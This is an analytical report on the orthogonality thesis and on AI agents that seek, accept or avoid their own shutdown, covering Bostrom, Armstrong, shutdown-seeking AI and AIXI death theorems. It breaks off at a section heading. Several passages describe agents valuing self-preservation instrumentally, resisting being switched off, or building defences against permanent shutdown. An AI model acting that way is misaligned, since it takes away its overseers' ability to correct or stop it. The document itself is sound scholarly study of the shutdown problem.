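# The orthogonality thesis and goals that favour or ignore an agent's own non-existence

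## What the orthogonality thesis claims

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, however trivial or strange. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set it out in his 2012 article *The Superintelligent Will* and restated it with small changes in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The thesis matters to debates on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because, if it is true, nobody can infer from a machine's high intelligence that it will be benevolent.

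Read literally, the thesis also covers agents whose goal is to cease to exist and agents that place no value on continuing to exist. Whether it applies to them depends on its exact wording and exceptions, and on what it means for software to end.

### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental reasons

Bostrom starts from the space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. Evolution gave humans motives concerning food, injury and offspring, and it would probably give an intelligent alien similar ones. An artificial mind need not have any of these. Bostrom's examples include an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimal places of pi indefinitely, or to maximise the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can ever affect.

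Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whether or not those ends are worth having. Philosophers often use "rationality" in a broader sense that also judges the ends. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) explains that a philosopher might call a person irrational for wanting above all to count the world's blades of grass, while an economist would ask only whether the person's preferences are in order and whether the person acts on them. Bostrom's sense is close to the economist's, but it also requires the agent to be good at getting what it wants. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, defends the thesis at greater length in *General Purpose Intelligence* and thinks "efficiency" would be the better word.

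Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to distinguish intelligence from rationality. A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still plan superbly, which is all that "intelligence" requires. Bostrom argues similarly about morality. Suppose moral facts exist and anyone who fully understands them must act on them. An agent might still plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants to stop existing for no further reason. Many people would call that goal irrational, and they may be right, but the agent could still be intelligent in the sense the thesis uses.

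A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, as Tarsney (2025) puts it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* remarks that Bostrom's book never defines the term, but its usage is settled enough. An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps to achieve a final goal. The pi calculator's only reason to secure electricity is instrumental, since its computers run on it. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system has goals at all. Armstrong's informal test is whether the system brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is one of its goals.

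### What "more or less any" and "in principle" add

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so each point on a graph of the two stands for a possible agent. He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go together with "more or less any final goal".

The words "in principle" make this a claim about logical possibility. Bostrom adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might not be easy, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. He also thinks that simple goals such as calculating pi would probably be easier to build in than human-like values, but that is a separate claim about engineering, and the thesis is not evidence for it. Armstrong distinguishes whether an agent with a given goal can exist from whether humans could build one. Real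 designers of AI systems will use particular methods to aim at a small region of the space of goals, and he draws the modest lesson for them that high intelligence will not by itself produce the goals they hoped for.

Some criticism overlooks that Bostrom was writing about what is possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reads the thesis as assuming an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of evolved minds, but it bears on which agents are likely to arise, which Bostrom's wording leaves open. His phrase "more or less any" also falls short of absolute separation.

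The thesis therefore allows that a highly intelligent agent could want to stop existing, but it does not establish how many possible agents want this or whether anyone will ever build one. A possible goal also need not be achievable. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that tries to disprove a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic. The agent can pursue that goal intelligently, though it will almost certainly never succeed.

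### The exceptions

Bostrom attaches three qualifications to the graph.

The first concerns memory. A very unintelligent system may be unable to store very complex motivations. If a goal is a ranking of possible states of the world, and there are infinitely many such states, then there are more rankings than finite descriptions, so most goals are impossible for any finite agent to hold. Armstrong argues that, in practice, an agent cannot function as an intelligent being if it needs five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years each time it checks what the goal is.

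The second is about what it takes to have a goal. Storing a sentence in a machine does not by itself make it the machine's motivation. Bostrom suggests that for an agent to have a set of motivations, they may need to be properly connected to its decision-making, which again takes memory, processing power and perhaps intelligence.

The third applies to minds that can modify themselves. He notes that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The combination is possible at a given moment, but the agent's own actions would soon move it to another point on the graph.

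In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints "weak". *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) compares that passage with the one in his book and notes that the book drops the word but keeps the conclusion. It argues that the qualifications damage the thesis more than Bostrom allows. Agents cannot hold goals they cannot comprehend, and logic and physics stop countless self-undermining goals from persisting, so "strictly speaking" the exceptions defeat the basic point. The essay still accepts a looser version of the thesis, that the goals of possible intelligences vary far more than experience of humans and animals would suggest.

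Armstrong concedes that the "Orthogonality thesis, taken literally, is false." One of his counterexamples uses the fact that every consistent formal system of sufficient strength has a Gödel statement, which the system cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it would become if it were improved, and this goal is mathematically incompatible with certain changes in its intelligence. Other goals refer to the agent's intelligence directly, like the wish to be much less efficient, or indirectly, like the wish to impress people who would prefer the agent to be less efficient. Armstrong therefore restricts the thesis to the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He treats this as a claim about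 which states are possible, and declines to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely over time.

Read literally, Armstrong's restriction allows a goal of non-existence, since the goal refers to the agent's existence and not to its intelligence. But his reasons for the restriction also count against this goal. An agent that wants to be less efficient "won't stay there long", he writes, and it is hard to see how such an agent became intelligent in the first place. Both remarks apply at least as strongly to an agent that wants to stop existing. So the thesis, read as a claim about possible states, covers a highly intelligent agent with this goal, but whether such an agent could arise or last is a separate dispute about intelligence and selection. Indifference to one's own survival is a much easier case because it takes almost no memory to represent, doesn't refer to intelligence, and gives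 the agent no reason to move to another point on the graph.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's second thesis gives grounds for predicting some of what a superintelligent agent would do, even if its final goal could be almost anything. He claims that several instrumental values are "convergent", meaning that an agent that attained one of them would be more likely to achieve its goal, and that this holds for "a wide range of final goals" and across a similarly wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these values. He lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He includes self-preservation because an agent that still exists can often do more to achieve its goal.

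Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering work on this idea, but he avoids Omohundro's term "drives" because it suggests a felt urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to file them. An agent likewise reaches a convergent value by reasoning from what it already wants, and if that reasoning fails in some case, the agent has no separate urge to pursue the value anyway.

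The wording is cautious. Each convergent value raises the chance of success without guaranteeing it, and does so for a "wide" range of goals and situations rather than all of them. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a critique of arguments that AI will seek power, takes this formulation as "a leading statement" of the idea. There are also stronger versions, some from Bostrom himself, who introduces the thesis by speaking of objectives useful for "almost any final goal". Tarsney quotes the "wide range" wording but then works with a more demanding notion, on which a goal is convergent if most final goals make it rational to pursue it. A wide range of goals can still be a minority. For example, if three hundred out of a thousand possible goals gave their holders a reason to survive, and those three hundred were very unlike one another, they would be a wide range but not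 most.

The orthogonality thesis is compatible with the "wide range" form of the convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis implies that agents with a great variety of goals are possible, including some for whom survival is useless or harmful. The convergence thesis implies that survival is useful to agents with many different goals, so even many exceptions would not refute it. Bostrom gives exceptions to other entries on his list. An agent may have no use for more intelligence if it can rely on expert advice, or may want to remain ignorant of certain facts. He also cites the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. If he had claimed that every possible goal gives a reason to survive, a single coherent goal of non-existence would have made the two theses incompatible.

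### Two kinds of indifference to survival

The phrase "an agent that does not care whether it survives" often causes confusion because it can mean that the agent places no final value on survival, meaning it does not value survival for its own sake, or that it does not value survival at all. In his discussion of self-preservation, Bostrom notes that humans seem to place some final value on their own survival, but that artificial agents need not, and designers might build some that place none on it. He adds that even these agents would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, value survival instrumentally, as a means to what they do value.

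An agent has final indifference if it does not value its survival as an end in itself. It has overall indifference if, all reasons considered, it has no preference between continuing and ceasing to exist. The pi calculator has final indifference, but it still strongly prefers to keep running if it expects to compute a trillion more digits by running and none by stopping, and nobody else will compute them.

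A formula makes the gap exact. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes that designers should aim for AI systems that are indifferent to their own continuation, and defines the condition as follows. Let *s* and *s′* be two states of the world that differ only in whether the agent is operating. Let *G* measure how far the agent's final goal is achieved, and let *U* be the agent's utility function, which gives a number to each state according to how strongly the agent prefers it. The agent is existentially indifferent if, for every such pair,

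*U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)*

An agent that meets this condition, called final indifference, prefers existing to not existing by exactly as much as its existence helps its goal, and places no extra value on being alive. The pi calculator meets the condition because both sides of the equation come to a trillion digits, but it would still resist being switched off. Mao accepts that such an agent may correctly judge that its continued operation serves its goal, and act on that judgement.

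Overall indifference requires *U(s) = U(s′)*, and it neither implies nor follows from Mao's condition. An agent that meets Mao's condition is indifferent overall only when its existence makes no difference to the goal, for instance when an equally good replacement is ready to take over. An agent that values its own survival can also be indifferent overall, if its continued existence harms its other goals by exactly as much as it values existing.

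In the third case, an agent has a self-ending goal, so *U(s′)* is greater than *U(s)*. It prefers to end and will give something up to bring that about, whereas an agent with overall indifference would give up nothing either to end or to continue. The goal need not mention the agent. For example, if an agent wants the world to use as little electricity as possible, and it uses more than it could save elsewhere, switching itself off serves that goal best.

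### Shutdown and non-existence

Shutting down a software agent, in the sense of halting it, does not always end its existence. Someone can pause a program and resume it, run many copies of it at once, or delete it from one machine while it keeps running on another. This report has so far treated an agent's end as a simple event, which is roughly true for animals but not for software.

The literature on shutdown uses both notions. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They suggest defining shutdown as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold, a condition that a sleeping machine meets. Elsewhere they consider what follows if shutdown implies that the agent does not exist. A thinking agent can be certain that it exists, as Descartes argued, so under this definition it could never wrongly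 believe that it had already shut down. This argument fails under the threshold definition, because an agent can be wrong about how much computing power it is using. They also distinguish temporary from permanent shutdown. An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown may first set up defences so that nobody can permanently disable it while it is "asleep".

A language model can be retired without being deleted or even completely halted. A model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds, and an operator who keeps them can restart the model at any time. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make past models available again (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). It formally retired one model, Claude Opus 3,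 on 5 January 2026, but paying subscribers could still use it afterwards, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

It is harder to say whether a stored file amounts to survival. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that moving from one computer to another can satisfy an interest in survival, and they compare running an emulated human brain to waking from a coma. In both cases the mind runs again, whereas archived weights may never do so. The essay *Model weight preservation* welcomes Anthropic's promise as a precedent, but argues that the case for storage as a direct benefit to the models is weaker and more philosophically fraught than it first appears.

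What counts as an agent's non-existence depends on what the agent is. For an experiment that trained language models to identify with different things, Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, defined five things a model's "I" might refer to, each with its own condition for ceasing to exist. The table gives these conditions, and its last column applies each one to a case in which an operator halts a running model and stores its weights.

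| What "I" refers to | When it ends | After a halt with the weights stored |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No copy of those exact numbers exists anywhere | It continues |
| The running instance | This process ends, even if someone saves or replays its context | It has ended |
| The model family | The lineage has no members left | It continues |
| The goal | No system pursues that objective | It continues if another system pursues the objective |
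| The preferences | Nothing has those preferences any more | It continues if another system has them; a stored file is a doubtful case |

The same act by the operator thus counts as an ending on one row, does not count as one on two, and is undecided on the rest. Bostrom made part of this point in 2012. He wrote that because software agents can change bodies or make exact duplicates, keeping a particular physical copy running need not matter much to them, and that the continuity of their goals may be a key part of what survival means for them. A pi calculator with a twin on another machine can accept its own shutdown as long as the twin keeps calculating, so its acceptance would not show that it was willing to let pi calculation stop.

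What an agent that wants to end will try to do depends on what it takes itself to be. If it takes itself to be one running process, halting that process is enough. Goldstein and Robinson report a reviewer's suggestion of a much more dangerous self-conception, in which the agent regards itself as identical with all of its copies or similar versions. Such an agent might try to destroy the whole world to make sure that none of them is left running.

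## The view that an agent of any intelligence could want or accept its own end

The orthogonality thesis seems to allow an agent that plans for its own non-existence, however that is defined, as skilfully as another agent plans to compute more digits of pi. It also seems to allow an agent that has an ordinary goal and does not resist its own end once it has nothing left to do. The case that both are possible rests on Armstrong's longer defence of the thesis, examples of goals that an agent's survival does not help achieve, and theorems about an ideal agent that avoids or seeks death depending on the numbers its designers use for its rewards.

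### Armstrong's three steps, applied to the goal of ceasing to exist

Armstrong defends his restricted version of the thesis first for agents that could exist in theory, then for human-level AI that people could build, and finally for superintelligent AI. His evidence gets weaker with each step, so it matters how many of the steps hold for an agent whose goal is to end its own existence.

For theoretical agents, Armstrong relies on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and acts to collect as much reward as possible, where a reward is a number it receives at each step. AIXI works with any reward signal, so anyone who can measure a goal can give AIXI that goal by rewarding it when the goal is achieved. No computer can run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines an agent with similarly unlimited resources designing a smaller agent, one that could exist in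 the real world, to pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. The smaller agent is possible if the design would work in the thought experiment, even though the designer could not exist.

Two difficulties arise when an agent's goal is its own end. The first is that an agent that no longer exists cannot collect a reward for having ended. Designers can avoid this problem by giving the agent a negative reward for every step on which it still exists, so that it does best by existing for as few steps as possible. The second is that "its own end" refers to a different agent depending on who has the goal. An ideal designer that wanted to stop existing would build a machine to destroy the designer, and that machine need not want to end itself.

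Armstrong's list of what an opponent of the thesis must believe includes a version that avoids the second difficulty. He imagines a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build an efficient algorithm with goal *G*. In a footnote, he suggests the motive might be a powerful being that will destroy everyone if they fail to design the algorithm, but promises never to use it. The designers don't need to share the goal. Anyone who thinks no intelligent agent could want to stop existing must think this society would fail to build one that did.

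The opponent must also believe that no reinforcement learning (training by reward) or evolutionary pressure could ever produce an efficient agent with goal *G*, and that a rich human society set on achieving *G* could not achieve it. Armstrong thinks this last claim contradicts everything known about human nature. If the society's goal were its own extinction, its members' competence would hardly prevent them from achieving it. All these claims follow from the claim that no such agent can exist, so refuting any one of them refutes that claim. Designers might also create an intelligent agent whose overriding aim is to die, so the fact that evolution is unlikely to produce one doesn't by itself help the opponent.

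Armstrong next considers human-level AI. Some designs contain a separate utility function, which designers can simply replace with another. Neural networks and human brains have no such part, so he looks for other methods. An AI could have any goal that a person has ever had, he reasons, if only because the AI might be a digital copy of that person's brain. Some people have wanted to die, so by this reasoning an AI could want to die too. It is less clear that an AI could have dying as a final goal, since people often want death for the sake of something else, such as an end to pain or the safety of others. A copy of such a person would want to die for the same reason.

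Armstrong's method for turning instrumental goals into final ones fails when the goal is to stop existing. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and he proposes to put the gunman and the victim into one program. A simple routine, the gunman, checks progress towards the goal and punishes or erases the rest of the program if progress is too slow. But a threat of erasure gives the victim no reason to pursue its own end, because it faces erasure either way. The routine would need power over something that the victim cares about and that will outlast the victim.

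Some of his other methods are more useful for producing an agent with the goal of ceasing to exist. He describes an "anti-agent" whose only aim is to frustrate another agent's plans. If the other agent plans to keep it running forever, the anti-agent has a reason to stop. He also suggests, more speculatively, operating directly on an agent's goals, for instance by taking a devoted charity worker's motivation and replacing saved lives with paperclips. He concludes that methods like these would almost certainly yield a human-level AI with any goal that humans can comprehend. That would include the goal of ceasing to exist, which people can easily comprehend.

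Armstrong's best argument about superintelligent AI uses an "Oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could attach an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal *G*. The human-level AI would ask what each available action would lead to and take the one that best achieved *G*, so the pair would amount to a superintelligent agent with that goal. If *G* were to end the whole system for good, the human-level AI would ask which action was most likely to do that. An opponent must therefore say that Oracles are impossible, or that they would become inaccurate when asked about their own end.

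Another of his arguments involves switching an AI off. A superintelligent AI devoted to human welfare would work on an unrelated goal for a day if it expected a good enough reward afterwards. Its operators could take the day's work, turn the AI off without giving the reward, and start a fresh copy the next morning. This would fail only if it were possible to create an algorithm that does the work when nobody is going to turn it off, but impossible to create one that does the same work when somebody is. That is hard to believe, so the example supports the idea that skill at a task does not depend on surviving it, though not the idea that an intelligent agent would accept its end, because the AI in the example expects to survive and collect its reward.

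Armstrong separates two ways of denying the thesis for superintelligent AI. "Convergence" is the claim that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He replies that designers who suspected this would do all they could to prevent it. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have, and he admits his arguments are weaker against it. He also says his results make the thesis more likely for agents people could build, but do not prove it.

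Self-ending goals are a natural candidate for incompleteness. Armstrong expects superintelligence to come from a process such as directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, and an agent that ends itself at the first opportunity would not survive any such process. His argument is therefore weakest for self-ending agents that people would have to build by gradual improvement.

### Goals that survival does not serve

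An agent can accept or prefer its own end without having a goal about its own existence. The usual reason for expecting otherwise, which *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces to Omohundro, is that a destroyed or disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective. But this counts against ending only if there is still progress to make and nobody else will make it equally well. Even then, the agent's presence may harm the goal more than its work helps it.

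The table groups goals by how the agent's end affects their achievement. As before, *G(s) − G(s′)* is the difference the agent's continued operation makes to its goal.

| Bearing on survival | Example | *G(s) − G(s′)* | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal needs the agent to continue | Compute as many digits of pi as possible, when no other machine is doing so | Positive | Another machine takes over the calculation |
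| The goal is already achieved | Make 32 paperclips by noon, when noon has passed and the paperclips exist | Zero | Nothing, since the deadline has passed |
| A successor serves the goal equally well | Keep a garden watered, when an equally good machine stands ready | Zero | The successor breaks down or has other aims |
| The agent's presence hinders the goal | Have no computer running anywhere, when the agent runs on the last one | Negative | Somebody starts another computer that only this agent can stop |
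| Ending is the final goal | Be shut down | Negative | Staying a little longer would make a permanent shutdown more certain |
| Every continuation scores below non-existence | Lose a point for each minute of operation, with no way to gain points | Negative | A way of gaining points appears, or ending also costs points |

Most of these results depend on the situation as well as the goal. Bostrom accounts for this in his argument for self-preservation, which assumes that the agent has a final goal that extends into the future and could help achieve it if it still existed.

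The deadline in the paperclip example matters because Bostrom argues that an agent may have reasons to continue even after it has apparently finished. His example is an agent whose goal is simply to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could repeatedly check that they met the specification and correct any mistakes. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and checking used up nothing it cared about. A deadline removes this reason, because no correction made after noon could make it true that there were 32 good paperclips by noon. So an agent with a finished goal is indifferent to its end only if nothing it could still do would affect whether the goal was met.

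An agent that accepts replacement by a successor may still object to an end with no successor, like the pi calculator with a twin. Mao tried to distinguish the two attitudes in Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 by announcing replacement in one set of prompts and a permanent end with no successor in another. Mao worried that the model's calm about replacement might be an extended form of self-preservation, in which it identified with its future versions.

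The agent that wants no computer to run anywhere shows that the same goal can favour survival at first and ending later. While other computers are running, the agent has an instrumental reason to survive so that it can stop them. Once its own machine is the last one running, the goal gives it a reason to shut that machine down. An observer who saw only the first stage might think the agent was determined to live.

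The last two rows of the table describe agents that would end themselves given the chance, but for different reasons. An agent whose final goal is shutdown, like those Goldstein and Robinson propose, would still choose to end if its circumstances became pleasant or productive. An agent that loses a point a minute chooses to end only because every alternative is worse, and would rather continue if continuing began to earn it points.

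Sorting goals one at a time is not enough to predict what an agent will do about its own end, because it may have several final goals and its choice depends on how they weigh against one another. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that self-preservation can help with one of an agent's goals without helping with its goals taken together. Suppose an agent values digits of pi and human welfare, and its continued operation would lead to a catastrophe for humanity. The first goal favours survival, but the two together may not. One could predict that an agent would preserve itself despite the catastrophe by assuming that it places no final value on human welfare, or that its other goals outweigh the catastrophe.

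### Death in a model of an ideal agent

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a precise mathematical treatment of the case in which every continuation scores below non-existence. It examines what AIXI and closely related agents would do about their own deaths. The answer depends on how AIXI predicts what will happen to it.

AIXI acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. It doesn't know what produces its percepts, so it considers every computer program that might be doing so and discards those that contradict what it has already seen. It gives each remaining program *q* a weight that depends on the program's length *ℓ(q)* in bits:

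*weight of q = 2^(−ℓ(q))*

A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits gets about a millionth, so AIXI favours simple explanations without ruling out complicated ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime, averaged over the weighted programs. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) calls AIXI more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, because a computer can only approach AIXI's choices in the limit and never calculate them outright.

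Some of the programs that AIXI considers may fall silent after a certain action and never produce another percept. No algorithm can identify all of these programs in advance, so AIXI has to leave them in. As a result, the probabilities it gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If *h* is the history so far, *a* the action, and *ν(e | h, a)* the probability that percept *e* comes next, then

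*chance of death = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a)*

where the sum runs over all possible percepts. If there are only two, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of death is 0.1. The interpretation is natural in this setting because the agent is nothing more than a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on and the agent never acts again.

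Death could also mean entering a state that the agent can never leave, in which it receives the same percept and reward for ever. Martin and colleagues prove that the two definitions lead to the same behaviour if that reward is 0 (their Theorem 5). They take any environment with missing probability and construct a second one that assigns this probability to a new "death percept", which has a reward of 0 and repeats for ever. The value of a course of action is the sum, over all future steps, of each possible reward times its probability, with later rewards usually counting for less. Histories without death have the same probabilities in both environments, and each step spent dead adds 0 to the sum. Every course of action therefore has the same value in both environments, so the agent makes the same choices.

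The agent therefore treats death as worth exactly 0, even though nobody wrote that number into it. So an agent can also plan around its death without explicitly representing death.

The main results concern AIμ, an agent that resembles AIXI but knows the true probabilities of its environment from the start. An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. Martin and colleagues assume that some available action has a value other than 0, which excludes situations in which nothing is at stake. If rewards are never negative, that action must have a positive value, so AIμ prefers it to certain death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, any action that leaves some chance of another percept has a negative value, so AIμ takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

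One case easily turns into the other. For example, an agent can either die at once or live for ten more steps and receive a reward of 0.5 at each. Later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

| Rewards | Total for living | Total for dying | The agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each step alive, 0 for each step dead | 5 | 0 | To live |
| 1 less for each step alive, death left at 0 | −5 | 0 | To die |
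| 1 less for each step, alive or dead | −5 | −10 | To live |

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the agent's choice, because every course of action loses the same total. In the second row, dying avoids the loss, so the subtraction reverses the choice. In the third row, the death state also loses 1 at each step, so living is again better by 5. A designer who shifted the rewards for a technical reason, without thinking about death, could turn an agent that avoids death into one that seeks it.

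Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards in effect sets the strength of a universal agent's drive for self-preservation, and they tentatively suggest a safety device based on this. The result matters for the orthogonality thesis because the agent is equally intelligent in all three rows, with the same knowledge and the same ability to plan. Its attitude to death depends on how the value of death compares with the value of living.

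Intelligence can still affect whether an agent chooses death when rewards can be positive or negative. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1 and death is worth 0. A poor planner that can't find a way to live that earns more than −0.5 per step would choose death. A better planner might find a way to earn 0.1 per step, and would choose to live. Theorem 8 rules this out by assuming that every reward is negative, so even the most skilled agent can't find a way to live that is better than death.

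The theorems deal only with certain death, but the same arithmetic applies to risks. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) has an example with two actions. The careful action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives 2, but half the time the agent dies before receiving it. The first reward counts for a half, the next for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the careful action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so the agent prefers the careful policy. If both rewards are lowered by 3 and death stays at 0, the careful policy is worth −2 and the risky policy −1/3. The agent then prefers the risky policy, and the chance of death makes that policy more attractive.

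AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and Martin and colleagues show that its learning is biased because it only observes histories in which it has survived. Each time it takes a real risk and lives, it becomes more confident that there was no risk, and its estimate of the chance of death from the actions it takes tends towards zero. It can still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. By the same reasoning, a learner with negative rewards that survived a dangerous action, even by luck, would think that action less likely to kill it but would still prefer to die.

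### Other ways to value an ending

An agent that loses reward at every step seeks death as the least bad option, without having death as its final goal. Wyeth and Hutter's work also allows for agents that do have death as their final goal. They extend AIXI to many goals besides reward by giving it a utility function that assigns a number to every possible history, including histories that stop. One such function gives a history that ends after *n* cycles a utility of 2^(−*n*), and a history that never ends a utility of 0. An ideal agent with this function would try to end as soon as possible. It needs no reward after its death, because the utility is assigned to the whole history.

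They require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make very little difference to it. The function just described meets this condition, so their result guarantees that a best policy exists. Some other self-ending goals do not meet it. Suppose an agent scores 1 − 1/*t* for ending at step *t*, and 0 if it never ends. Ending at any step after the first is better than never ending, but each step scores higher than the one before, so there is no best time to end. An agent that always waited for the next step would never end. Whether a self-ending goal leads an agent to end can therefore depend on how delay affects the score.

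Wyeth and Hutter also question the interpretation on which Theorem 8 depends. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor predictor, and then the missing probability represents the agent's ignorance of what comes next. They go on to examine an agent that responds to this ignorance by assuming the worst.

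The pessimistic agent treats silence as an endless run of the worst possible reward. If that reward is 0, it acts as Martin and colleagues describe. If rewards range from −1 to 0, it would score dying at −10 in the ten-step example and choose to live. Another approach is to ignore the programs that have gone silent and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which removes death from the agent's calculations. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that pessimism is the right response to ignorance, but their analysis means that negative rewards make an ideal agent seek death only if it also treats silence as worth 0.

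An agent's beliefs can also affect how it values death. Hutter suggests that AIXI would probably kill itself if its upbringing had taught it to expect the greatest possible reward forever afterwards, and probably would not if it expected the smallest. An agent with either belief expects to enter a permanent state with a very high or very low reward. Because it expects more percepts, it does not expect to die in the first sense that Martin and colleagues define.

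These results establish what certain ideal agents would do, and should be applied to real machines with caution. Martin and colleagues say it would be naive to expect every agent to behave like theirs, which no computer can run, and that the agents people eventually build may differ in ways their analysis misses. One likely difference is where an agent's goals come from. AIXI has a single reward signal, and adding a constant to it can reverse the agent's preference between death and survival. Wyeth and Hutter note that developers train leading AI systems mainly to predict the next piece of text, though reinforcement learning also plays an important role. A system trained this way may have no single scale on which its designers could set the value of its own end.

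## The view that intelligence or selection rules such goals out

The designers of an ideal agent like AIXI can make it seek death or avoid it by changing a few numbers. Several critics deny that real intelligence works like this. Some argue that intelligence always comes with values, which in living things serve survival. Others argue that a sufficiently rational agent would discover what is worth wanting and drop a pointless wish to stop existing. A more modest claim is that self-ending goals are possible, but agents that have them soon disappear.

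### Values as a condition of intelligence

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen traces values to how organisms keep themselves alive. A living thing is a network of processes that continually rebuild its parts, and it dies if they stop. Natural selection has removed the organisms that did this badly and given the rest internal mechanisms that steer them away from fatal mistakes. An animal that tastes a bitter berry, for example, spits it out before any poison can kill it. Intelligence grew out of these mechanisms and still serves them. Even vision picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the neutral background.

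This claim about how minds have arisen does not limit which minds are possible. But Heylighen also makes an argument that he applies to every intelligence, natural or artificial. Any agent faces far more possible courses of action than it can examine. For example, a chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30^60 possible sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem. Heylighen thinks an agent can avoid it only if its values pick out what is relevant before it starts to reason, so an agent with one overriding goal and no other values would be overwhelmed by the possibilities.

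This is a good reason to think that an intelligent agent needs some way of telling what matters, but not that its own survival must matter. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) cites the game-playing program AlphaZero as an AI system that is already superintelligent at its task. AlphaZero can't examine every sequence of moves either. Instead, it relies on what it learned in training about which positions tend to lead to a win, without considering its own survival. An agent whose goal was to stop existing could likewise learn which steps tend to bring it closer to that goal.

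Heylighen says the frame problem is worst for open-ended goals, such as removing every possible obstacle to paperclip production, because the list of obstacles, from hurricanes to burrowing rodents, would be endless. Many self-ending goals are much more limited. For example, an agent that wants one process to halt may need only a single command. But an agent that wants no copy of itself ever to run again faces the same problem, since it would have to consider everyone who might restart it.

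Heylighen's account of current AI also separates intelligence from survival, since he considers large language models remarkably intelligent but thinks they have no drive to maintain themselves. If the electricity failed, a model would stop and would do nothing to restore the supply. People select these systems for usefulness, so the systems acquire preferences that suit their users, although they may also pick up self-preservation from the human texts they learn to imitate. Even if intelligence always brings values with it, those values depend on what the selection was for, so a process that rewarded a willingness to stop existing could produce an intelligent agent with that willingness.

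Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. Even if he is right, the thesis could still be true. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis requires only that at least one possible agent could have a given goal, not that every design be compatible with every goal. Its example is AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, which can care only about functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. Nobody could easily alter it to care about creating huge diamonds. If no language model could want to stop existing, that would be a similar limit on one kind of design.

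Heylighen's account implies that self-ending goals are unusual in evolved minds but possible. The mechanisms that guide an organism are only substitutes for natural selection, and they sometimes fail, as when an animal eats a sweet fruit that is poisonous. Selection eliminates organisms that make such mistakes systematically. Heylighen also thinks that evolved minds have many partly conflicting values, which limit one another. One would therefore expect a wish to stop existing to appear occasionally in an evolved mind, usually in competition with other wishes, but not to become the dominant goal of a whole species.

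### Moral insight as a motive

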